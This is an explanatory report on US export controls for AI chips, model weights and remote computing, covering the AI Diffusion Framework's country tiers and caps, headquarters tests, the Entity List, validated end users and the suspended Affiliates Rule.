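# Country Tiers and Entity-Level Trust in Frontier AI Access Rules

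## What do AI access rules control, and how can they sort users?

AI access rules are the government regulations and company policies that limit who may buy advanced AI chips, rent large amounts of computing power, or use the most capable ("frontier") AI models. The US government's rules are mainly in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which specify when an item needs a licence, based on its destination, user and use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The EAR cover civilian goods that also have military uses, and since October 2022 BIS has repeatedly tightened the controls on chips used to train large AI models. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the aim as keeping US computing power away from foreign actors who could use it for weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation.

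Every AI access rule restricts something and sets a test for who may have it. Most disagreements are about the test, but the choice of what to restrict comes first because it limits which tests are possible.

### Four things a rule can restrict

Chips are the most familiar target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grades them largely by total processing performance (TPP), which is calculated from a chip's operations per second and the bit length of those operations. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) set one threshold at a TPP of 21,000. Data-centre chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below that threshold and face milder review. Many of these chips are made outside the United States, but the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) still cover them if their makers used certain US software, technology or equipment,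 as the law firm Covington explains.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot switch that copy off. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. BIS never enforced the framework. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS deleted the weights category and most of the rest of the framework in November 2026.

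A customer can also rent chips in someone else's data centre, sending data over a network and receiving the result, which may be a finished model. BIS advised in January 2009 that selling computing capacity this way fell outside the EAR, and it repeated the advice in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under that advice, a company that could not import a chip could still rent the same chip abroad. The November 2026 rule narrows this gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a restricted country. At 21,000 TPP per chip, that is about 570 chips. The licence requirement still applies to the chips rather than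 the rental, and the old advice on cloud computing survives in part.

Remote use of a model is further removed from hardware, since a person or program sends a request and receives an answer without any chips or weights changing hands. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented, and lawyers dispute whether such access is an export. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone, which a developer cannot do once the weights have left its control.

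### The vocabulary of export control

The legal meaning of "export" is broader than the ordinary one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) starts with the ordinary case, a shipment or transmission out of the United States. Under the agency's *§ 734.14 Reexport* (2016), a re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another. Under its *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016), an in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within one foreign country.

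If a US firm sells a server to a distributor in Malaysia, that is an export. If the distributor ships it on to Thailand, that is a re-export. If the Thai buyer then sells it to another company in Thailand, or keeps it and puts it to a different use, that is an in-country transfer. A US-origin item stays under US jurisdiction at every step, however many times it changes hands.

A deemed export occurs when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, for instance by letting a foreign engineer study a design. The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even though nothing is shipped. The same release abroad, to a national of a third country, is a deemed re-export. Either one needs a licence only if an actual export to the person's country would need one, according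 to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024).

A licence is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a transaction that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) would otherwise prohibit. A licence exception is a standing permission that lets exporters who meet its conditions go ahead without applying. To find out which applies, the exporter classifies the item, checks the destination against a country chart, and then checks the end user and end use. BIS's *Guidance on reexports* (2015) warns that the end user or end use may trigger a licence requirement even when the destination does not.

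An export that needs a licence may still be approved, depending largely on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the application unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Under case-by-case review, they assess each deal without that presumption. The January 2026 rule moved H200-class exports to users in China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions. Among other things, the exporter must certify that US customers will not wait longer for their chips, keep shipments to China and Macau to no more than half of the volume shipped to US customers, and have an independent US laboratory test the goods. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year, since a presumption of denial also discourages firms from applying.

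### Four keys for sorting users

The simplest way to sort users is by physical destination, meaning where the chips will sit or where the user is. The EAR sort countries into groups for this purpose. The most relevant here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. China here includes Hong Kong, and the AI chip rules name Macau separately but treat it the same way. A country tier is a group of countries whose residents or companies all face the same access rule. The 2025 framework set up three such tiers.

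Under a headquarters test, an exporter sorts customers by where they and their ultimate parent companies are headquartered. BIS has applied this test to advanced chips since November 2023. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the agency's retreat from the 2025 framework left exporters unsure whether the test still applied, and BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did and that it covers a Chinese company's subsidiaries wherever they operate.

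Named-entity rules sort users by whether they appear on a list. The best-known list is the Entity List, the BIS register of organisations and addresses to which exports need a special licence, in most cases even for ordinary goods. BIS can also use a list to grant access, by approving organisations in advance as trustworthy recipients.

Deemed export rules sort people by personal nationality, but a new citizenship or permanent residence can change how a person is classified. Under Bureau of Industry and Security guidance, a Chinese citizen who later becomes a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, and an Indian citizen who gains permanent residence in Britain counts as British. The rules do not cover permanent residents of the United States. If a licence is needed, the employer files a separate application for each person, with a passport, work authorisation and a résumé that explains any gaps.

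The headquarters test is a country rule applied to companies, much as the nationality key is a country rule applied to people, although people often describe it as a way of judging companies. The exporter has to investigate a particular company, sometimes through several layers of ownership, but the result depends only on which country the investigation identifies. Two Chinese firms with opposite records therefore get the same result.

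The two designs are therefore ends of a range. At one end, every user in a place gets the same treatment. At the other, an entity-level rule grants or removes access based on an organisation's own identity, ownership or conduct. Between them, a headquarters test still sorts users by country, but uses the country where the company or its parent is based rather than where the user is. Exemptions for particular uses also take into account some of what the company does. The November 2026 rule combines several of these approaches. It requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which is a destination rule, but waives it for companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent if the supplier files reports. Its separate control on remote computing depends on where the customer is headquartered but exempts commercial recommender systems, the software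 that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

### Three users under each key

Suppose a rule restricts only China, including Hong Kong, and sorts users by one criterion at a time. It could be applied to a Chinese company's data centre in Singapore, a US bank's office in Hong Kong, and a Chinese citizen who works for a Canadian firm in Toronto.

| Key | Chinese company's data centre, Singapore | US bank's office, Hong Kong | Chinese citizen employed in Toronto |
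|---|---|---|---|
| Physical destination | Admitted | Refused | Admitted |
| Headquarters or ultimate parent | Refused | Admitted | Admitted, through a Canadian employer |
| Named entity | Refused only if listed | Refused only if listed | Refused only if the employee or employer is listed |
| Personal nationality | Depends on each member of staff | Depends on each member of staff | Refused, unless a Canadian permanent resident |

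Sorting users by headquarters instead of destination reverses the result for both organisations but doesn't change it for the Toronto employee. Sorting by nationality blocks the employee and divides the staff within each organisation. In the Hong Kong office, for example, an American banker may log in but a colleague with a Chinese passport may not. Under the named-entity key, everyone has access until an official has a reason to list them, so the results depend on how much the government knows.

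US rules consider both a user's location and where its parent company is headquartered, which makes the outcomes less straightforward. A Singapore data centre with a Chinese parent needs a licence for advanced chips because of its parent and, since November 2026, because of its location too. The January 2026 rule opened case-by-case review for H200-class chips going to users inside China but kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies everywhere else, so the same firm faced a milder standard for a delivery to Shanghai than for one to Singapore.

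The bank's Hong Kong office needs a licence like any other user in China, even though the bank has a US parent. The waiver for American companies covers the five countries that BIS singled out for diversion risk (the risk that goods end up with someone other than the approved user), and Hong Kong is not one of them. The office could, however, seek case-by-case review for chips of the H200 class.

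In the Toronto example, the answer depends on which of the four things is involved. The Canadian firm can buy chips whatever its employee's nationality; even the worldwide chip licence in the 2025 framework did not apply to deemed exports or re-exports. One provision of the EAR lets foreign employers share controlled chip technology with regular staff who are nationals exclusively of certain partner countries, but China is not one of them. Under the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, the employee and every Canadian in the office would have lost access. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada went to court over the order.

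### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A sorting key can fail by restricting harmless users (over-inclusion) or by admitting dangerous ones (under-inclusion). These failures can be measured as the share of harmless users the rule refuses and the share of dangerous users it admits. Which users count as harmless depends on the rule's aim. A bank that checks payments for fraud is harmless if the aim is to stop Chinese military and intelligence services from training advanced models. But if the aim is to keep powerful hardware off Chinese territory, the same bank's server room in China counts as a danger, whoever owns it.

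Suppose the aim is the military one, the bank is what it appears to be, and the Singapore data centre trains models for a defence contractor. A rule based on destination would then wrongly refuse the bank and wrongly admit the data centre. A headquarters test would correct both errors. But if the data centre only ranks products for an online shop, the headquarters test wrongly restricts it, and BIS's exemption for recommender systems addresses that sort of case. The headquarters test would also admit a Malaysian-owned reseller that quietly passes chips to China. The licence requirement for five high-risk countries addresses that problem, but honest Malaysian firms now need licences too.

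Most adjustments to an access rule reduce one error by increasing the other, either admitting fewer dangerous users but excluding more harmless ones, or the reverse. The order to Anthropic was close to one extreme. It covered every foreign person in the world, so it shut out all foreigners without a licence, whether dangerous or harmless. Only better information about individual users, which somebody has to collect, reduces both errors together.

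A regulator will also tend to hear far more about over-inclusion than about under-inclusion, whichever is the larger problem. A company that loses access knows it and can complain, apply for a licence or sue, while a dangerous user whom the rule admits has every reason to keep quiet.

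## How did the AI Diffusion Framework sort countries?

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Unlike earlier chip controls, it required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country. It then eased that requirement by different amounts depending on the country and, in some cases, the company. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports.

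### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) favoured 18 partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands and four Nordic countries (Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland). The others were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The United States was on the same list, so American companies got the same benefits. BIS said it chose these places because their governments had taken steps to stop advanced technology from leaking to adversaries, and because their business environment would encourage firms to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests.

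A company could buy any number of advanced chips without a licence if the company, its headquarters and its ultimate parent were all located in these places. The German subsidiary of an Indian company, for example, did not qualify. The buyer had to certify that it would get BIS's permission before passing the chips to a company outside its group or renting such a company enough of them to train a very large model. The supplier had to send BIS the certificate once the buyer's purchases reached 253 million units of total processing performance (TPP), equivalent to about 16,000 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips.

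Macau and Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, were at the other extreme. The framework left the strict controls on them unchanged, with a presumption of denial for shipments to these destinations and to companies headquartered in them. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Afghanistan, Belarus, Cambodia, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Cuba, Eritrea, Haiti, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Nicaragua, Somalia, Sudan, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe.

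Every other country fell into the middle group, so it included countries as different as Switzerland and Yemen. It also included India, Israel and Singapore, as well as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which the market research firm TrendForce describes as emerging major investors in AI. Poland and the Baltic states were in it despite belonging to NATO. Lawyers and analysts usually call the three groups Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3.

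### The national cap and small orders

For each country in the middle group, BIS would presume approval of licence applications until the chips it had licensed reached 790 million TPP, and would refuse applications after that. The cap covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027. According to TrendForce, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated the cap at 49,901 H100-equivalent chips per country.

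The cap limited the stock of licensed chips in a country, so a chip that broke down or left the country freed up room under the cap. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count towards it. To stop suppliers from reserving room they did not need, BIS required a purchase order or an equivalent contract with each application, and licences would generally last one year instead of the usual four.

A government could get its country's cap raised by up to 100%, to nearly 100,000 H100s, by giving the United States assurances about protecting the chips. BIS created a list for countries that had done this, but it was empty when the rule came out.

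Small orders needed no licence. A customer outside the embargoed countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, as long as neither it nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in an embargoed country. *Computational Resource Control*, an analysis from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, notes that these chips did not count towards the national cap. The regulation defined the customer as the ultimate parent, so a company could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. The customer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the exception did not cover sales through distributors.

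BIS also exempted private companies that developed, manufactured or stored the chips, provided the final customers were outside the embargoed group. A Malaysian factory could therefore assemble AI servers without using Malaysia's cap, but it could not use them to train a model.

### How approved companies could exceed the cap

A validated end user (VEU) is an organisation that BIS approves in advance to receive controlled items without a licence for each shipment. BIS opened the VEU programme to data centres in October 2024, and the framework later split the data-centre programme into universal and national statuses.

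Universal status was for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States or one of the 18 partners. A single approval let a company build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed group, but the company had to give BIS 180 days' notice before chips went to a new site.

In return, the company accepted limits on where it put its computing power. It could place no more than 25% of its total outside the favoured countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside them. A company headquartered in the United States also had to keep at least half of its total at home. If it had one million H100s, it would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have put up to 250,000 in the middle group, with at most 70,000 in any single country there.

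National status was open to companies from the middle group as well. Each approval covered one country, and the limit was a fixed amount of computing power that rose over time:

| Period | Limit per company in each country (TPP) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| April–June 2025 | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| July–September 2025 | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
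| October–December 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| January–March 2026 | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| April–June 2026 | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| July–September 2026 | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| October–December 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The last column assumes 15,825 TPP per chip, which is very close to the H100's rating. Every limit is an exact multiple of that number, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) probably started from round numbers of chips. BIS said the limits were about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. By 2027 a single approved company could have held more than six times the national cap. Several such companies could have operated in the same country, and none of their chips would have counted towards that cap.

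AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulation, lists the many security requirements that both kinds of VEU had to meet. Each data centre had to meet FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud security, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Its server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion-detection system with a 15-minute response time.

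Operators also had to keep former employees of embargoed countries' governments, armed forces and intelligence services from entering a data centre unescorted. They had to remove from their supply chains advanced chips and networking equipment made by companies from those countries, and report almost any investment from those countries. They also had to account for their chips to BIS twice a year.

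Applicants for national status also had to list their current and potential customers and explain how they would verify that the chips had not left the country. BIS suggested, as one method, timing signals between the chips and nearby secure servers, since a reply from farther away takes longer.

A country's group therefore set the default, which an approved company could exceed, but approval still depended partly on the country. Only companies from the favoured group could apply for universal status, and the security guidelines made national status conditional on an arrangement between the host government and the United States. The main text of the regulation was less strict, providing only that BIS "may" seek government assurances before granting national status. If either government ended the arrangement, BIS could revoke the company's status regardless of the company's conduct.

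### The control on closed model weights

The framework also required a licence to export the weights of closed models, meaning those whose developers have not published the weights, if they were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (roughly, additions or multiplications). BIS used this count as a proxy for capability and said it would consider better measures as they became available.

The Bureau of Industry and Security showed how to count the operations needed to train a simple network with N learned parameters. Processing one piece of training data takes about 2N operations, and adjusting the weights takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes about 6ND operations. By this formula, a model with one trillion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion pieces of data.

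Developers might have tried to stay under the threshold by having one large model generate the training data for another. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to count the operations used to train it as well.

Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models trained with less computing power than would be needed to match the best open model. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model if a better one was free to download. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved, although in January 2025 BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers could also modify an open model without bringing it under the control, as long as the additional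 training stayed within a limit. The regulation set that limit at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the operations needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher, but BIS's preamble gave the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵.

For controlled weights, where a company was headquartered mattered more than where the weights were kept. A company from the favoured group could store them in any country outside the embargoed group if the site met the main security requirements. Anyone else needed a licence, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial. An American developer could run its model on its own secure servers in Malaysia, but it would almost certainly not get a licence to give the weights to a Malaysian company. The control also applied to weights trained abroad on chips covered by US export rules.

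BIS placed no new restrictions on using a model remotely by sending it requests over a network. It presented this as a way for the rest of the world to benefit from frontier AI while the weights stayed in secure places. The June 2026 order to Anthropic restricted this kind of remote use.

### A 60,000-chip campus in Malaysia

Suppose a company wants to build a data-centre campus with 60,000 H100s in Malaysia, which was in the middle group. At 15,825 TPP each, the chips come to 949.5 million TPP. The outcome depends on who owns the campus and which route the owner takes.

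| Route | Limit in H100s | Result for 60,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | About 1,700 per customer per year | Would take more than 35 years |
| Ordinary licence | About 49,900 for all licensed buyers in Malaysia through 2027 | About 10,100 chips too many |
| Ordinary licence after a government agreement | Up to about 99,800 | Fits if other buyers leave enough room |
| National VEU | 60,000 from April 2025, 80,000 from July 2025 | Exactly at the limit in the second quarter, comfortably within it from July |
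| Universal VEU | 7% of the owner's worldwide total | Fits if the owner has at least 857,000 |
| Any route, with a Chinese parent | None | Presumption of denial |

An ordinary licence would not have worked for a Malaysian-owned operator, because its campus alone would have exceeded the national cap. The government could have solved this with an agreement that raised the cap by at least 20%, but the campus would have used 60% of the cap even if it were doubled. National status was the better route because it left the cap untouched and gave the company room to grow, although under the security guidelines it still depended on an agreement between governments.

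A large American cloud company could have used universal status to place chips in Malaysia without any agreement with the country. The 7% limit would have kept smaller companies from building there on the same scale. A provider with 400,000 H100s could have placed only 28,000 of them in Malaysia under universal status, but it could have applied for national status instead.

Two overlapping provisions would have applied to an American company seeking an ordinary licence. One gave companies with a US or allied headquarters a presumption of approval with no cap, while the other applied the national cap to all shipments to middle-group countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's preamble supports the more generous reading, because it describes the cap as applying to users headquartered outside the favoured group.

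Both kinds of VEU also needed BIS's permission to train a model above the weight threshold outside the favoured countries. The campus would have had the hardware to do so. The H100's rating works out at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and if its chips each achieved 40% of that in a real training run, the campus would reach 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks. Without that permission, the operator could still have run finished models there or rented out the chips for that purpose.

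### The case for tiers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave diversion as its first argument, citing credible reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy restricted chips. The headquarters test already covered those subsidiaries, but it works only if the exporter identifies the parent company. A worldwide licence requirement would let BIS examine large sales itself before the chips left. Harithas's 2025 CSIS paper, *The AI Diffusion Framework*, also treats keeping chips from reaching China as one of the main variables the framework had to balance.

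The argument is stronger for large shipments than for small ones. When BIS first restricted chip sales to China in 2022, it reasoned that even small numbers of advanced chips could help the Chinese military. Yet the small-order exception would have let a company receive 1,700 H100s a year based largely on its own certificate. Suppliers had to send these certificates to BIS, so it would have learned about the shipments, but it would not have reviewed each sale as it does with a licence application.

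A second aim was to keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States and allied countries. BIS argued that this would give governments and developers time to understand the risks of each new generation of models and work on safeguards before the ability to build such models spread. BIS also wanted model weights to stay in places with strong security, because a thief who obtains them can immediately copy them and send them anywhere.

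The tiers were also meant to reward better security. A middle-group company that met the standards could get far more chips than the national cap allowed, and its government could get the cap raised. BIS said the caps would encourage companies to seek VEU status. Companies would have had little or no such reason to improve their security under a flat ban or unlimited access.

However, the tiers restricted many countries that posed no obvious threat. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) called it surprising that the limits reached countries the United States does not consider adversaries. BIS answered that some risk of diversion exists everywhere, even in allied countries with strong export controls. That risk justifies some oversight, but it does not explain why a careful Swiss company should start with the same limits as one in a country with weak controls. The Swiss company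 could apply for VEU status, but it would have to pay for the security upgrades and might have to wait for its government to reach an agreement with Washington.

### Would the caps have limited anyone?

Most buyers would have stayed well below the caps. A university or an ordinary business rarely needs 1,700 H100s in a year, and BIS expected the whole framework to generate only about 800 additional submissions. The caps targeted companies and governments planning very large data centres. One campus like the Malaysian example would have exceeded a country's entire default cap.

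The caps would also have become tighter over time, but only relative to the largest training clusters, which grew while the national cap stayed the same through 2027. TrendForce reports CSIS's warning that better hardware could effectively shrink the caps, but the national cap was a fixed amount of computing power, so a country with better chips would have needed fewer of them. By BIS's figures, the national cap in early 2025 was about 25% larger than the limit for one national VEU, which BIS had set a generation behind the frontier. By 2027, the cap would have been less than a sixth of that limit.

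The cap alone would not have stopped a middle-group country from training a model above the weight threshold. A single buyer with all 49,900 H100s, running them at 40% of their rated speed, could have reached 10²⁶ operations in about two months. BIS said the caps would let these countries develop any model short of the frontier, which was true only if the frontier kept moving well beyond 10²⁶.

The caps would also have mattered less if buyers could have turned to another supplier. Harithas thought this unlikely in the short term, because Huawei, the leading Chinese alternative, was at least one or two generations behind Nvidia in performance and manufacturing. He was more concerned about how middle-group countries would adapt in the long run, once they had seen how far US export controls could reach.

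## How do entity-level rules decide whom to trust?

BIS was judging individual organisations long before the diffusion framework let approved companies exceed their country's limit. Its methods are denial by name, approval by name and classification by headquarters location. They differ most in who makes the decision and what an organisation can do to change it.

### Denial by name

The Entity List began in February 1997 as a measure against nuclear proliferation, and its scope has since grown. Under the current standard, set out in the Affiliates Rule (Federal Register, 2025), officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or that there is a significant risk it will. They don't have to show that the organisation broke a law. For example, a foreign company that trains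 AI models for a Chinese-headquartered customer could be listed without any export violation if the models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* explains.

The End-User Review Committee, a group of government departments, makes the decision. The Commerce Department chairs it, the State, Defense and Energy Departments are members, and the Treasury joins where appropriate. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member can propose a name, and the committee normally votes within 30 days. Adding an organisation to the list takes a majority, which is three votes whether or not the Treasury takes part. Removing an organisation or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote, so one department can block it. A department that loses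 a vote can appeal to two higher committees and finally to the President.

A listed organisation can ask to be removed by sending supporting information to the committee's chair. The same departments then vote on the request under the same rules. Their decision is final within the agency, and the organisation can't use the ordinary appeals procedure in the EAR. The committee also has to review the list regularly to check whether the reasons for each entry still apply.

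Listing isn't always a complete ban. The committee can set the licence requirement and review policy for each entry, so two listed companies may face different restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) describes the usual policy as a presumption of denial but notes that exporters can always apply for a licence. The committee can also keep a decision off the public list by sending an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that specified exports now need a licence.

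On 23 November 2026, BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips, and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS cited a significant risk that advanced computing products would reach unauthorised customers, according to International Business Times' *US Blacklists Nvidia-Linked Firm Over China Chip Fears* (2026). Investigators were still examining whether Nvidia chips had gone to China.

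ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that the investigation began in 2024. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put the company on its internal "no-sell" list, and US and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. The public listing came about 17 months later. The 30-day limit did not prevent this delay, because it starts only when the chair circulates a proposal. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed before the listing, but other suppliers had no Entity List entry to warn them until then.

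One of the seven companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of the technology group Alibaba. Because its parent is Chinese, suppliers already needed a licence to send it advanced chips. The listing extended that requirement to other goods covered by US export rules.

### Approval by name

The committee that approves validated end users has the same core members as the Entity List committee, but its voting rules are the reverse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to approve an organisation but only a majority to withdraw approval.

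| Decision | Vote required | Effect of one department's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Add a company to the Entity List | Majority | Does not block the listing |
| Remove a company from the Entity List | Unanimous | Keeps the company on the list |
| Approve a validated end user | Unanimous | Blocks the approval |
| Withdraw a validated end user's approval | Majority | Does not block the withdrawal |

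In each case, the voting rule makes it easier to restrict access than to grant or restore it. If the Defense Department distrusts a company that the other members trust, the company stays on the Entity List or fails to become a validated end user, unless a higher committee overrules the objection. This reduces the risk of admitting a dangerous company but raises the risk of keeping out a harmless one.

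The government has to gather the evidence itself to list a company, whereas a company that wants to become a validated end user usually applies and supplies the information. The government can also nominate a company, which is free to decline. The committee has 30 days to decide after its members receive the complete application, not counting time spent waiting for more information from the applicant.

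Approval covers only the items that the committee names. A company approved for one kind of equipment needs another unanimous vote to add a second kind. The great majority of organisations are on neither list, and their treatment depends on their location, their parent company and what they want to buy.

### Classification by parentage

Under the headquarters test, the exporter finds out where a customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, then applies the regulation's rule for those locations, with no committee vote.

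Exporters had doubted whether the test still applied after the decision not to enforce the diffusion framework because, for the most powerful chips, the framework had moved the test into the section of the EAR that contained the new worldwide licence requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) settled the question on 31 May 2026, explaining that the decision did not affect the test because the test was older than the framework.

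The guidance allowed legitimate data-centre operators to keep using and servicing their existing chips until further notice, provided they were otherwise following the rules. Two weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the test also covers equipment containing the chips, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement by selling complete servers.

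The guidance doesn't define "headquartered" or say how large a stake makes one company the parent of another. A wholly owned subsidiary of a Chinese company is easy to classify, but a joint venture with equal partners is harder, as is a group whose holding company is registered in one country while its managers work in another. Crowell & Moring advise exporters to trace a customer's ultimate beneficial owners, the people at the end of the ownership chain. In its November 2026 rule on remote computing, the Bureau of Industry and Security also told data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to check for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in an embargoed country or Macau. An exporter may therefore have to look for minority owners and informal control, even though the licence requirement depends on where a headquarters is located.

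A company restricted under the test has no list entry to contest, and evidence of good conduct will not change its classification. Its supplier can apply for a licence, but applications to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad face a presumption of denial. Without a licence, the restriction ends only if the company's ownership or headquarters changes.

The test is quick to apply when ownership is clear, and BIS doesn't have to investigate each company before the restriction takes effect. But the exporter makes the initial judgement, usually with less information than the government has and with a financial interest in finding that the sale needs no licence.

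### Why BIS wrote the Affiliates Rule

A list of names covers a corporate group only if officials know which of its companies to name. Before September 2025, BIS applied the Entity List under what it called a "legally distinct" standard. Restrictions on a listed company also covered any branch it opened in the same country under another name, because the branch was legally the same company. They did not cover a separately incorporated subsidiary until BIS listed it too.

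BIS argued that this standard let listed companies get around the restrictions by creating new firms, which BIS then had to spend time and resources finding and listing. On 29 September 2025 it replaced the standard with the Affiliates Rule, which automatically applied Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which one or more listed companies together held at least 50%, directly or indirectly. The rule also covered companies owned by organisations on BIS's separate list of military end users or by some people and firms under Treasury sanctions.

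The Treasury had long used a 50% threshold for its own sanctions. BIS reasoned that exporters already had to check ownership for that purpose, so the same threshold would be easier for them than a lower one. It still asked the public whether the threshold should be lower, and it kept the power to list companies below it by name.

The change moved much of the work of identifying restricted companies from BIS to exporters. Under the old standard, an exporter could find every organisation covered by the Entity List by searching the government's screening list. Under the Affiliates Rule, that search would miss unlisted subsidiaries, so exporters had to establish who owned their customers. They were also strictly liable, so an exporter could break the rule through an honest mistake. BIS acknowledged that ownership information might be scarce, especially where the listed owner was a private company.

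If an exporter knew that a listed company held a stake in its customer but could not find out how large the stake was, it had to resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exception before going ahead. A significant minority stake or shared board members did not trigger the restrictions automatically, but BIS treated them as warning signs that called for further checks.

BIS expected the Affiliates Rule to produce only about 245 more licence applications a year, according to the Federal Register notice that later suspended the rule. That figure leaves out most of the cost to business, because exporters would also have had to investigate many customers whose orders turned out to need no licence.

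An affected company could ask the End-User Review Committee to exclude it from its owner's entry, and BIS expected about 30 such requests a year from affiliates of companies on the Entity List. To grant a request, the committee would have to conclude that the company posed no significant risk of diverting goods to its listed owner. Because an exclusion changes an existing entry, it would need a unanimous vote.

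The Affiliates Rule's main weakness as a way of judging individual companies is that it restricts a subsidiary based on facts about its owner. BIS accepted a version of this objection for its Unverified List, which names companies whose use of US goods it could not verify. It did not extend the rule to those companies' subsidiaries, because the subsidiaries might not themselves meet the standard for listing. For the Entity List, BIS considered the risk that a subsidiary would pass goods to its parent serious enough to restrict the subsidiary in advance.

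### What happened on 9 November 2026?

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. After trade talks with China, the White House announced on 1 November 2025 that it would suspend the rule for a year, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. The suspension began on 10 November and restored the "legally distinct" standard. The rule would return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless BIS extended the suspension.

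The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) took effect on 9 November 2026 and continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. As of early December 2026, therefore, majority ownership by a listed company does not by itself bring a subsidiary under the Entity List.

China made a matching concession on the day the US extension took effect, extending its suspension of export controls on 16 US organisations by two months. It had put them on its export control list in April 2025 and banned exports to them of goods with both civilian and military uses, but later suspended those measures. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that a Commerce Ministry spokesperson linked the decision to the eighth round of trade consultations with the United States. DIGITIMES's *US-China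 trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) likewise connects the US extension with the trade truce.

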